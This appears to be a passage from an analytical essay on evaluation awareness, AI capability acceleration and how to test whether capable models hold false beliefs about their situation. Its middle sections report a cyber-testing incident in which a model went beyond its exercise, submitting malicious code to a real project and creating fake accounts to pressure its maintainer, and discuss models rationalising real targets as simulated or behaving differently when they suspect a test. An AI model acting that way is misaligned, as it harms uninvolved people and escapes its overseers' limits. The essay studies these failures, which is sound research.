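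This result counts against the idea that larger models lose track of their situation, at least among models small enough for outsiders to study with probes. But a probe shows only that the information is present in the model, not that the model uses it. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), which covers 11 models, uses "evaluation awareness" only as a working label for such information. It also warns that a higher average score on its probe may not mean that a text seems more like a test to the model. So a probe can separate two groups of texts without showing how often the model would mistake a real situation for a test.

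### Spotting tests and mistaking reality for one

Suppose a model flags 95% of tests as tests, and also flags 2% of real situations. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, 98% of its flags are right. Now suppose that developers release the model, and that only 1 in 1,000 of the situations it meets is a test. In a million situations, the numbers are:

| | Tests | Real situations |
|---|---|---|
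| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Flagged as tests | 950 | 19,980 |

The model raises 20,930 flags, and about 95% of them are wrong:

$$\frac{19{,}980}{20{,}930} \approx 0.95$$

The model is exactly as good at telling tests from reality as it was on the benchmark. Its grounding on this question, the difference between the two rates, is still $0.95 - 0.02 = 0.93$. But real situations are now so common that the model's 2% error rate on them produces far more flags than the tests do. For half of the flags to be right, the model would have to flag fewer than 0.1% of real situations.

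A model could allow for this by treating a flag as weak evidence of a test. Here, a flag raises the probability of a test from 0.1% to about 4.5%, which is too low to justify acting as if nothing were real. However, the model would need to know how rare tests are, and that depends on the kind of task. A request to break into a fictional company's network is nearly always an exercise, so a model is right to assume that it is in one, but the servers and people it comes across may not all be part of the exercise.

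Studies of evaluation awareness mostly measure how often models spot tests. Nobody seems to have published how often models mistake ordinary use for a test, although Järviniemi and colleagues mention that some models say they are in a simulation even in deployment. Such mistakes are also easy to miss, because nobody has a reason to look when a model wrongly thinks a real request is a test but answers it normally.

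### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked several models to retrieve protected data from simulated networks. The institute's *Incident Report* explains that AISI gives models open internet access and disables some safety filters to find out what they can do. Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of its 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

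In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

Mythos 5 correctly judged that it was in a test but misjudged the people it was dealing with. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which it judged that the site hosting the project was probably "genuinely real", though it apparently still treated the developers as part of the exercise. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports that it concluded "the consequences are genuine" and carried on. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in August AISI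 still didn't know when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

To find out, Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the run from just before the model submitted the code. On long tasks, a model's history is periodically replaced by a summary. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, using a simulator with no internet access to supply the responses. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the task.

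After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. But even with all 16 edits, it went ahead with the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. So an explicit order usually stopped the model, even though learning that the target was real had not.

Of the other six models in this experiment, all but Opus 5.5 also frequently attacked in conditions where they said that doing so would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, since only three models showed a clear gap between words and actions when asked only whether the maintainer was real. In Anthropic's own replays, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time from one point in the run, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored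 risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

One problem with the replays is that the maintainer really was simulated. A model that realized this could have attacked without harming anyone and without being deluded. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it so often suspected a simulation. They think the problem is much smaller for Mythos 5.

### False belief or indifference

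If Mythos 5 attacked because it falsely believed that the maintainer was simulated, correcting that belief should have stopped it. The edits changed its answers but not its actions, which suggests that it recognized the maintainer was real and that this made no difference to whether it attacked.

However, the belief a model expresses when questioned may not be the one it acts on. GPT-5.2, for example, used a faulty step in a long proof but rejected the same step when asked about it alone. Similarly, Mythos 5 may have judged the maintainer to be real when questioned but, while working, acted on the belief that the maintainer was simulated.

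Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 was probably engaging in motivated reasoning, in which the wish to finish a task shapes what the model concludes. For instance, it found a file in the project with instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, though a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the model were merely confused, we would expect some of its bad arguments to support the opposite conclusion.

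A belief a model reaches this way is sincere but ungrounded, because the model would have reached it no matter who the maintainer was. Researchers can distinguish such a belief from indifference by changing what the model concludes and checking whether its actions change too.

In September 2026, Anthropic replayed incidents in which its models had attacked real systems during exercises. The models' instructions said that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. One unreleased research model stopped its attack in only 5.5% of replays. It stopped every time when Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the environment was real, and never when the inserted statement was that the environment was simulated. This model's actions depended on what it took to be true, although the inserted sentence may also have worked as a hint about what to do.

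Mythos 5 was harder to influence. In its incident, it uploaded a harmful package to a public software library. Anthropic replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to this plan and added evidence that the internet was real. The model then said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of them. Only a plain statement that the system was live on the public internet made it abandon its original route every time. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

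Mythos 5 behaved more like an agent that carries on unless it is certain the harm is real than like one that is simply deluded or completely indifferent. Anthropic calls this recklessness. Such an agent could be perfectly calibrated and still be dangerous, because it would go ahead even if it thought there was a 90% chance that the target was real.

A model may also ignore a fact because it considers the fact irrelevant. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. When asked, it said 89% of the time that the company was real, and 75% of the time that it had permission to access the company's systems. Further evidence that the company was real hardly changed how often it accessed them (from 69% of replays to 67%), but a notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%. Its false belief was about permission, so an experimenter who varied only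 how real the company seemed might have concluded that Opus 4.7 didn't care whom it harmed.

Examining models' internal states might eventually settle such cases. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal states into sentences. In 19% of the actions where Mythos 5 wrote that its environment was simulated, the translation indicated that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the translations sometimes include things that aren't in the internal states. It had already corrected a July report that the models believed their targets were simulated, saying that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote.

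### How the belief changes during a long run

Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence that it failed to act on. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the package incident on its own, and the copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the run, the model's output had clearly identified only 1% as such.

Part of this difference is reasonable, because the copies saw each result without the surrounding context, and the original model had been told it had no internet access. Suppose this made a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and each later sign was three times as likely if the internet was real. If the signs were independent, five of them would be enough to tip the balance:

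$$\frac{3^5}{99} \approx 2.5$$

The signs that Mythos 5 was acting on real systems weren't independent, since a very good simulation would produce all of them. But as the signs accumulated during the run, the model became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems. It did so in up to 88% of its answers shortly after it committed to its plan, and in almost none by the time it published the package. The rate partly recovered after a later summary replaced the model's history.

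The model's own recent actions seem to have been part of the problem. It stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic reminded it of the task's limits immediately before a harmful action, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. Even a very capable model can therefore recover poorly from a false belief if it keeps acting on that belief.

### Whether capability explains the difference

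Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 gave more invalid justifications than less capable Anthropic models, as we would expect if there were a capability threshold. In their 100 exercises, Mythos 5 also tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 8% for the older Opus 4.8. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra.

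But these rates also depend on skill. When Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 didn't complete an attack, the main stated reason was a practical obstacle. A more capable model can overcome more obstacles, so it may do more harm without being any more mistaken.

The newest Anthropic models don't fit the idea of a capability threshold. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver harmful code in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. Anthropic also scored its models for biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. Opus 4.8 had a median of 5, Mythos 5 had 4, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 both had 1. Anthropic considers Mythos 5.1 the most capable of these, so the difference probably comes from training. But the later models suspected much more often that their conduct was being tested, and they may have behaved better for that reason.

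In another set of simulated exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took severely harmful actions in about a third of runs, but only after saying, correctly, that the environment was simulated. These exercises can't show how often the models would mistakenly say that a real environment was simulated.

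## Detecting sudden gains in capability

Developers can only test models that already exist, so if a company's monitoring catches most harmful actions by one model, the company will probably rely on it for the next model too. This is reasonable when the next model is only slightly more capable. The same applies to epistemic stability. If capability rises gradually towards a level $c^*$ past which models lose their grip on reality, researchers may notice some odd beliefs in models just below it. But a single large gain could take a company from a model well below $c^*$ to one above it, with no model in between to study. The Google DeepMind safety plan by Shah and colleagues assumes that general capabilities won't jump like this.

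Like a sudden jump, faster growth in capability can put new models further ahead of a company's safeguard checks, but it does so gradually. Suppose a company needs six months to check its safeguards on a stronger model. If capability grows by 13.6 points a year, the newest models will be 6.8 points ahead of the last one it checked. If the pace doubles, they will be 13.6 points ahead. So it helps to know early whether capability has jumped (a break in level) or has a kink (a change in slope).

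### Jumps measured in years

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, measured sudden advances by how many years of earlier progress they were worth:

$$\text{years gained} = \frac{\text{actual value} - \text{value predicted by the earlier trend}}{\text{earlier progress per year}}$$

The group looked for advances equal to at least ten years of progress. In 2020 it listed ten that were clearly equal to more than a century of progress, including the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph, which replaced messages carried by ship.

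Dividing a gain by the previous yearly rate of progress gives a number of years, whatever the original units, so one can compare bridges with language models. But AI Impacts' criterion of ten years' progress in one jump is far too strict for AI. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, at 13.6 points a year, a model would have to gain 136 points to meet it. All the models that Epoch AI analysed from December 2021 to December 2025 fall within a range of about 104 points, from about 50 to 154. A much smaller gain could invalidate every safety test in use.

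The result also depends on which earlier trend is used. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, scored 135.2 in September 2024, and the full version, o1, scored 142.3 in December. This 7-point gain took about three months. It would have taken ten months at the older pace, so o1 arrived about seven months early by that measure, but only about two months early at the newer pace. Both estimates of how early o1 arrived are rough, since the interval for o1-preview's score alone runs from 130 to 140.

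### Which curve predicts best

Epoch AI dated the change of pace to April 2024 by fitting a line with one break to the 17 models that had set a new record. A line with a break has more parameters than a straight one, so it always fits past data at least as well. In a LessWrong discussion, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, one commenter points out that you can always use the extra parameter to remove the error on the last data point.

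Epoch AI therefore compared the two lines using scores that penalise extra parameters. It repeated the comparison on 2,000 resampled datasets, and the broken line scored better in 80% to 90% of them, depending on the scoring method. The timing and size of the change were much less certain. The break could have come between March 2023 and August 2024, and the speed-up could have been anything from 1.3 to 3.1 times.

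That whole range falls before the release of o1-preview, although Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models. The method may explain the early date, because it required the two parts of the line to meet and so didn't allow a jump. If reasoning models did bring a jump, the best-fitting line would have had to start climbing faster before they arrived.

A later study, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), allowed for a jump and used a stricter test. It fitted eight curves to each of four metrics. One was a straight line, one was a line that could have a break, and one was a pair of separate lines, for reasoning models and for all others. The other five bent upwards, and the steepest reached infinity at a finite date.

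Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to an early date, used it to predict the scores of later models, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It ranked the curves mainly by their prediction errors over the following six months. A curve that bends only to fit the last point will usually miss the next one, so this test removes much of the advantage of extra parameters.

| Metric | What it measures | Has progress sped up? |
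|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Combined performance on many benchmarks | Yes |
| METR time horizon | How long a task takes humans if a model completes it half the time | Yes |
| Combined maths index | Performance on several maths benchmarks | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 | Writing working code in five attempts, without external tools | No |

On the three metrics that sped up, the two separate lines gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level (a jump) and improved two to three times as fast as the others (a kink). But for each metric, several of the upward-bending curves predicted about as well. The two lines imply a steady pace from now on, whereas the steepest curve implies explosive growth.

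Epoch AI warns that "reasoning" is a loose label. In the same few months, developers also expanded reinforcement learning and let models use more computing power per answer. The three metrics that sped up mostly cover programming and maths, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well, so the acceleration may not extend to tasks that are harder to check. Progress on WeirdML may have kept its old pace because developers haven't trained models for such restricted conditions, or the benchmark may have had too little data to detect a change, with only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

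The best score across all companies can also start rising faster when no single company's progress has sped up, because a fast-improving company may overtake a slower one. Todd describes a similar effect in revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* OpenAI's revenue had been growing by a factor of 3 to 4 a year and Anthropic's by a factor of about 10. As Anthropic's share of the total increased, the leading companies' combined growth rose from a factor of 3.2 in 2024 to 4.7 in 2025 and an annual rate of 8 in early 2026.

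### How soon a change shows

If the best score had been rising by 15 points a year and began rising by 30, it would move above the old trend by 1.25 points a month. The uncertainty interval for Gemini 3 Pro, which led Epoch AI's list in late 2025, runs from 2.5 points below its score to 4.4 points above. By this rough estimate, the change would take about two to four months to stand out from the noise in a single score.

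At that point, the change could still be either a faster pace or a one-off jump. After three months, the faster pace has put the best model 3.75 points above the old trend, and a one-off jump of 3.75 points would look the same. After six months, the faster pace would put the best model 7.5 points above the old trend, while the jump would still leave it 3.75 points above. Identifying a kink, or lasting change of pace, therefore takes longer than noticing a change, and longer still if nobody releases a strong model in the meantime.

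METR's time horizon estimates are noisier at the top of the scale. Understanding AI gives the horizon as 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, a doubling about every five months. Epoch AI's copy of the data gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4.8 hours, with an interval from 1.8 to 20 hours. That interval covers about three and a half doublings, or a year and a half of progress at the same rate, so a sudden gain equal to five months of progress would not be detectable.

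### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. On the company's private version of the capability index, eight earlier models, ending with Claude Opus 4.6, had followed a line that rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above this line, so it arrived early by

$$\frac{5.8}{13.6} \approx 0.43 \text{ years}$$

or about five months.

Anthropic also calculated how much steeper the trend had become, and the result depended on where it placed the break. With a break at Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With a break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3.

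The range is so wide because a single model accounts for nearly all of the change. If the old trend would have continued at 13.6 points a year and the extra 5.8 points arrived over $x$ years, the ratio is

$$1 + \frac{5.8}{13.6\,x}$$

| Period over which the extra points arrived | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| 61 days, since Opus 4.6 | 3.6 |
| 134 days, since Opus 4.5 | 2.2 |
| One year | 1.4 |

Anthropic's ratios differ somewhat because it fitted lines to the actual scores. The ratio grows without limit as the starting date moves closer to the jump. The gain of five months is a better summary of a single surprising model because it doesn't depend on a choice of starting date.

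At the time, Anthropic attributed the gain to the work of its human researchers, not to help from AI, but gave few details. Another possible cause is the model's size, since Mythos was a new class of model, larger than Opus, and a company that trains a much larger model than usual should expect a one-off gain.

Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days later and was 1.0 point above the old line, within the margin of error. This fits the size explanation, since a research advance that worked equally well for every model should have lifted Opus 4.7 too. The result is weaker evidence against a lasting acceleration, because Mythos Preview had little time to help develop Opus 4.7, so any speed-up from using it would have appeared only in later models.

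Taken alone, Mythos Preview looks more like a jump than a kink, and a larger training run is a plausible cause. The cause matters for forecasting, because a company can't move to a larger class of model every two months. It matters much less for anyone relying on safety tests of Opus 4.6, because Mythos Preview was equally far outside the tested range whatever the cause.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

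By autumn 2026, there were more models to study. METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had access to training and computing data, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff.

METR's main estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times possible. On Anthropic's index alone, the ratio since October 2025 was 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to a METR passage quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

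According to thezvi, someone who looked only at public models could argue that capability jumped at Mythos without any other change in pace. The newer, unreleased models improved too quickly for that explanation, but there may still have been a jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fit the data quite well. If so, the ratio of 1.9 from fitting a single line partly reflects the jump, not just a faster pace.

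METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's view that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, progress without the added help from AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

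The 80% figure is the hardest to check because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to weigh it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

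Some of the unredacted evidence is weak. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these estimates very little weight because people answered quickly and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

METR also lists reasons why its main estimate could be wrong even if the data are right. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the past year look faster by comparison than it was. But further automation of research could make the estimate too low.

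### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Later in November, OpenAI published a different kind of record. During pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, developers measure the model's loss on text that they have kept out of the training data. If $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, the loss over $N$ tokens is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

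A lower loss means better predictions. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which calls the loss log-perplexity, measured it on OpenAI's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that solved open problems in mathematics. The typical probability (the geometric mean) that these models gave to the correct next token was therefore 37%, 40% and 47%.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a line with one break to the pretraining losses of 13 OpenAI models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

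The ratio is so large mainly because the loss fell slowly before the break. If it had fallen by 0.044 a year in the early period, the ratio would be 3.5, so errors in the older figures matter. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for GPT-4o's new way of dividing text into tokens. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, and the early curve would look flatter than it should. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the whole shape of the curve could be an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI had little held-out data to measure with.

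A real break could also have an ordinary explanation. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model released around March 2026 as the result of two years of research coming together. If gw is right, the steep decline partly reflects a backlog and should flatten once OpenAI has worked through it. gw treats this as the default explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out. OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power, and only in smaller part to automation, though it adds that AI has contributed to the design of the most recent models.

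The loss also misses much of what makes a finished model capable. As Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out, it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, compared losses with scores on the company's capability index. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures for four OpenAI models:

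| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, capability rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but was clearly less capable than o1 and o3. The acceleration that Epoch AI found when reasoning models arrived therefore barely shows in OpenAI's loss curve, which has its own break in 2026. Someone tracking only one of these measures would have missed a large change in the other.

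The loss also doesn't show what a model will be able to do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote the company's post, says nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. When OpenAI switched to the model with a loss of 0.76, solutions to open mathematical problems began arriving one after another. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 and admits that OpenAI may not be testing for them today. At the pace since February, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with almost three years at the earlier pace.

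Even a slower fall in the loss would be hard to interpret. Some text is inherently unpredictable, so the loss has a minimum, but nobody knows what it is. Suppose it is 0.60. A fall from 0.90 to 0.80 then removes a third of the avoidable loss, while a later fall from 0.70 to 0.65 removes half of what remains. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in the loss to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the minimum.

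### Gains in capability and changes in belief

None of these studies measured whether a model's beliefs about its own situation had become better or worse. A jump in a capability index means old safety results may no longer apply, but it doesn't show whether stability has risen or fallen.

Stability can also change when the index doesn't. For example, two OpenAI models scored similarly on Artificial Analysis's general index, but the guessing rate nearly halved from one to the next. A detector that tracked only general capability would not have detected this change.

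Pretraining loss comes closest to an exception because it penalises confident errors. The loss on a token is 4.6 if the model gave the correct token a probability of 1%, compared with 0.7 if it gave it 50%. If a pretrained model became confidently wrong about most things, its loss would rise sharply, but the loss of OpenAI's models has been falling. This is some evidence against a general collapse, at least in predicting code.

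A narrow delusion would barely change the loss, however. If one token in a thousand concerns a certain subject, and the model's probability for the correct token on that subject drops from 50% to 1%, the average loss rises by about 0.004. Ordinary progress on the other tokens would cancel out that rise in nine days at the pace Cotra and Denain measured for 2026. A delusion that began during reinforcement learning wouldn't affect the pretraining loss at all, because developers measure that loss before that stage starts.

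## How the claim could be tested

To test the claim, testers have to sort a system's beliefs into true and false ones. This is easy when they know more than the system does, but the claim is about very capable systems, some of which already know more than the people who grade them. When such a system holds an unfamiliar belief, testers may misjudge whether it is an insight or a delusion.

### When the judge knows less than the system

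*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, which would typically take a world expert about a day or less each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them with web search. Graders first gave it a lower score because several of its answers differed from the experts'. The experts then rechecked their work and found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra had been right in each of these cases.

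A faulty answer key can produce a false threshold. Suppose the key is wrong on 10 of 100 questions because the experts who wrote it share a misconception. A system that has learned the experts' views, including the misconception, might match the key on 95 questions. A system that answers every question correctly would match it on only 90. On a graph, measured accuracy would rise with capability and then fall, even though the more capable system made no mistakes.

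Faulty answer keys are common. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists re-examine apparent errors on six physics benchmarks. For three of these, they blamed 148 of 152 apparent errors on the question, the reference answer or the grading, and only four on the model. One grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of $P/(3\sqrt6)$ because the key wrote the same quantity as $\sqrt6P/18$.

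On four of the benchmarks, the physicists looked only at questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. This is a sensible way to find answers unfairly marked wrong, but it misses questions where the model gave the same wrong answer as the key. Measuring false beliefs also requires rechecking a random sample of the answers marked correct.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis shows that an entire field can work from a mistaken assumption. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether $n$ yes/no variables can be set so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves at most three of the variables. There are $2^n$ settings to try. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that no algorithm does fundamentally better, meaning that for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, none can solve every case in $2^{\varepsilon n}$ steps. Nobody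 could prove this, but many researchers built on it. Anthropic counts more than 800 papers that assumed it, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*.

In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, explain, the new algorithms need

$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

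steps. For large enough $n$, this exponent is smaller than any fixed fraction of $n$.

A month earlier, a tester whose answer key followed majority opinion would probably have marked "the hypothesis is false" as a mistake, and great confidence in it as a symptom. Ryan Williams of MIT had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years, though, and says in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* that he felt vindicated. But a system's belief that the hypothesis was false couldn't by itself have shown whether the system had discovered something or had gone wrong and happened to be right.

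This would have affected the key less than the headlines suggested. Brunner and colleagues show that many results based on the hypothesis still hold under a weaker hypothesis from 1990, with slightly changed exponents. For instance, the old hypothesis ruled out solving a planar version of 3-SAT in $2^{o(\sqrt n)}$ steps, and the weaker one still rules out $2^{O(n^{1/2-\varepsilon})}$ for every $\varepsilon > 0$. Statements of the form "if the hypothesis holds, this problem is hard" also remain true. A careful key would have included these conditional statements but not the hypothesis itself.

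Judges can be too generous as well. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It had found existing solutions in the literature (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). On the website that listed the problems, "open" meant only that the owner didn't know of a solution. Expert review doesn't reliably prevent such errors either. In *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, Allender and Williams (2025) argue that a journal article claiming to prove P ≠ NP, a famous conjecture in computer science, rests on an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms.

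### What each kind of check can show

A formal proof helps a weak judge the most. In a language such as Lean, a program checks that every step follows from the ones before, so the judge doesn't need to understand the argument. OpenAI and Anthropic both had Lean versions of their refutations. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* discusses an AI proof of a theorem that Yuen's 2016 work had left open. Yuen presumed the proof was correct, partly because it reportedly had a Lean version, but expected to need time to digest it.

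The judge still has to read the statement that the program checked. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the Lean version of OpenAI's refutation establishes a slightly weaker bound than the paper does. That bound is enough to refute the hypothesis, but it doesn't confirm the paper's exact figure. Formal proof is also limited to mathematics and to software with a precise specification, so it can't show that an email came from the manager.

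Experiments would have been useless for testing the Exponential Time Hypothesis. If we ignore constant factors and take logarithms to base 2, the exponent in the new bound is about $0.66n$ for $n = 2^{100}$ and $0.13n$ for $n = 2^{10{,}000}$. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type gain nothing on general 3-SAT below about $2^{6000}$ variables, far more than the roughly $2^{266}$ atoms in the observable universe. Even where experiments are possible, a correct result can come from a bad argument, and *PHYRD* (2026) warns that numerical agreement alone doesn't validate a derivation in theoretical physics.

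For beliefs about a system's own situation, however, experiment is the best check available. A tester can toss a coin to decide whether the manager approves the agent's plan, and then see what the agent believes. Because the tester arranged the situation, she knows the answer even if the agent is much cleverer than she is.

Forecasts let a judge grade beliefs about things that nobody knows yet. She can ask today whether a bill will pass by March and look up the answer in April. But one forecast reveals very little, since even a forecast that deserves 90% confidence is wrong one time in ten. If a system makes a series of forecasts at 90% confidence, it takes about 86 of them, with independent outcomes, to tell whether it is right 90% of the time or only 80% (for a test at 5% significance with 80% power, terms explained below). Beliefs about the distant future can't be graded in time to be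 useful.

Agreement between systems is the weakest of these checks, because systems that learned from the same texts can share mistakes. Suppose three systems are each wrong on 10% of questions. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on 0.1% of questions. If half of each system's errors have a common source, all three are wrong on at least 5%, which is fifty times as often.

Different models sometimes make the same mistake. On one problem in TheoPhysEval, models from Google, DeepSeek and the developer of GLM all calculated the lengths of curves instead of the areas of surfaces. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models found nearly the same refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on the same day, 16 October. Their agreement adds hardly any evidence beyond the two Lean proofs, and without the proofs it would have been much less convincing than it looks.

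Having AI systems check each other's work can still remove careless errors. Scientific American describes using many communicating agents as a known way to reduce false proofs and invented references. Having a system check its own work seems less promising. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write trick questions that met certain rules, then to explain and fix their failures. Of the retries that failed, 85% failed in the same way as the first attempt. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

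Weatherhead and colleagues also used three AI systems as judges. The AI verdict agreed moderately with the final human verdict (kappa = 0.54). The two human judges had agreed with each other about as well (0.55) before discussing their differences, so the task was hard for both the humans and the AI systems.

Reading the system's reasoning could help with these problems, but it calls for caution. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a study of open models in which 30% to 60% of the written reasoning steps had minimal effect on the answer. In another study, replacing correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text did not make a model worse at a formal task. A bizarre sentence in a model's reasoning is therefore a good reason to investigate, but not proof of a bizarre belief.

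### Questions that have no outside check

Some beliefs can't be checked by any of these methods. Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* argues that advanced AI systems will have to extend human concepts such as honesty and manipulation to situations no human has faced. If a system concludes that a subtle way of influencing a million people doesn't count as manipulation, these tests can't show whether it has understood the concept better than we do or has reasoned its way into accepting something terrible.

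Forecasts about AI are also hard to grade in time, but Carlsmith points out that people can practise on shorter-range or older forecasts and see who was right. Philosophy, and especially ethics, never provides such feedback, because we can observe what philosophers come to agree on but not whether they are right.

Carlsmith also takes seriously the possibility that some of these questions, such as whether it is morally acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, have no objectively correct answer. In that case, disagreeing with us wouldn't mean that a system had lost its grip on reality. It might know exactly how humans would extend the concept and still extend it differently. Carlsmith considers this a bigger problem than a lack of philosophical ability.

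Asking people to judge the system may not help, because the system may be able to influence their verdict. In one of Carlsmith's cases, the system can predict that people will give different answers depending on how it explains the situation to them.

A fair test should not count such conclusions as false beliefs, but it can often count mistakes about the facts they rely on. If an agent decides that it is acceptable to deceive its operators because they are simulated, the tester can check whether they are simulated without settling the ethics of deceiving simulations. Corabi suggests that a superintelligent AI might become stuck in sceptical doubt. No experiment can prove to the AI that the external world exists, but a tester can observe whether the AI stops acting.

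This makes the test fair but also narrower. However well a system did, we would learn nothing about its philosophical beliefs from the result.

### A test, step by step

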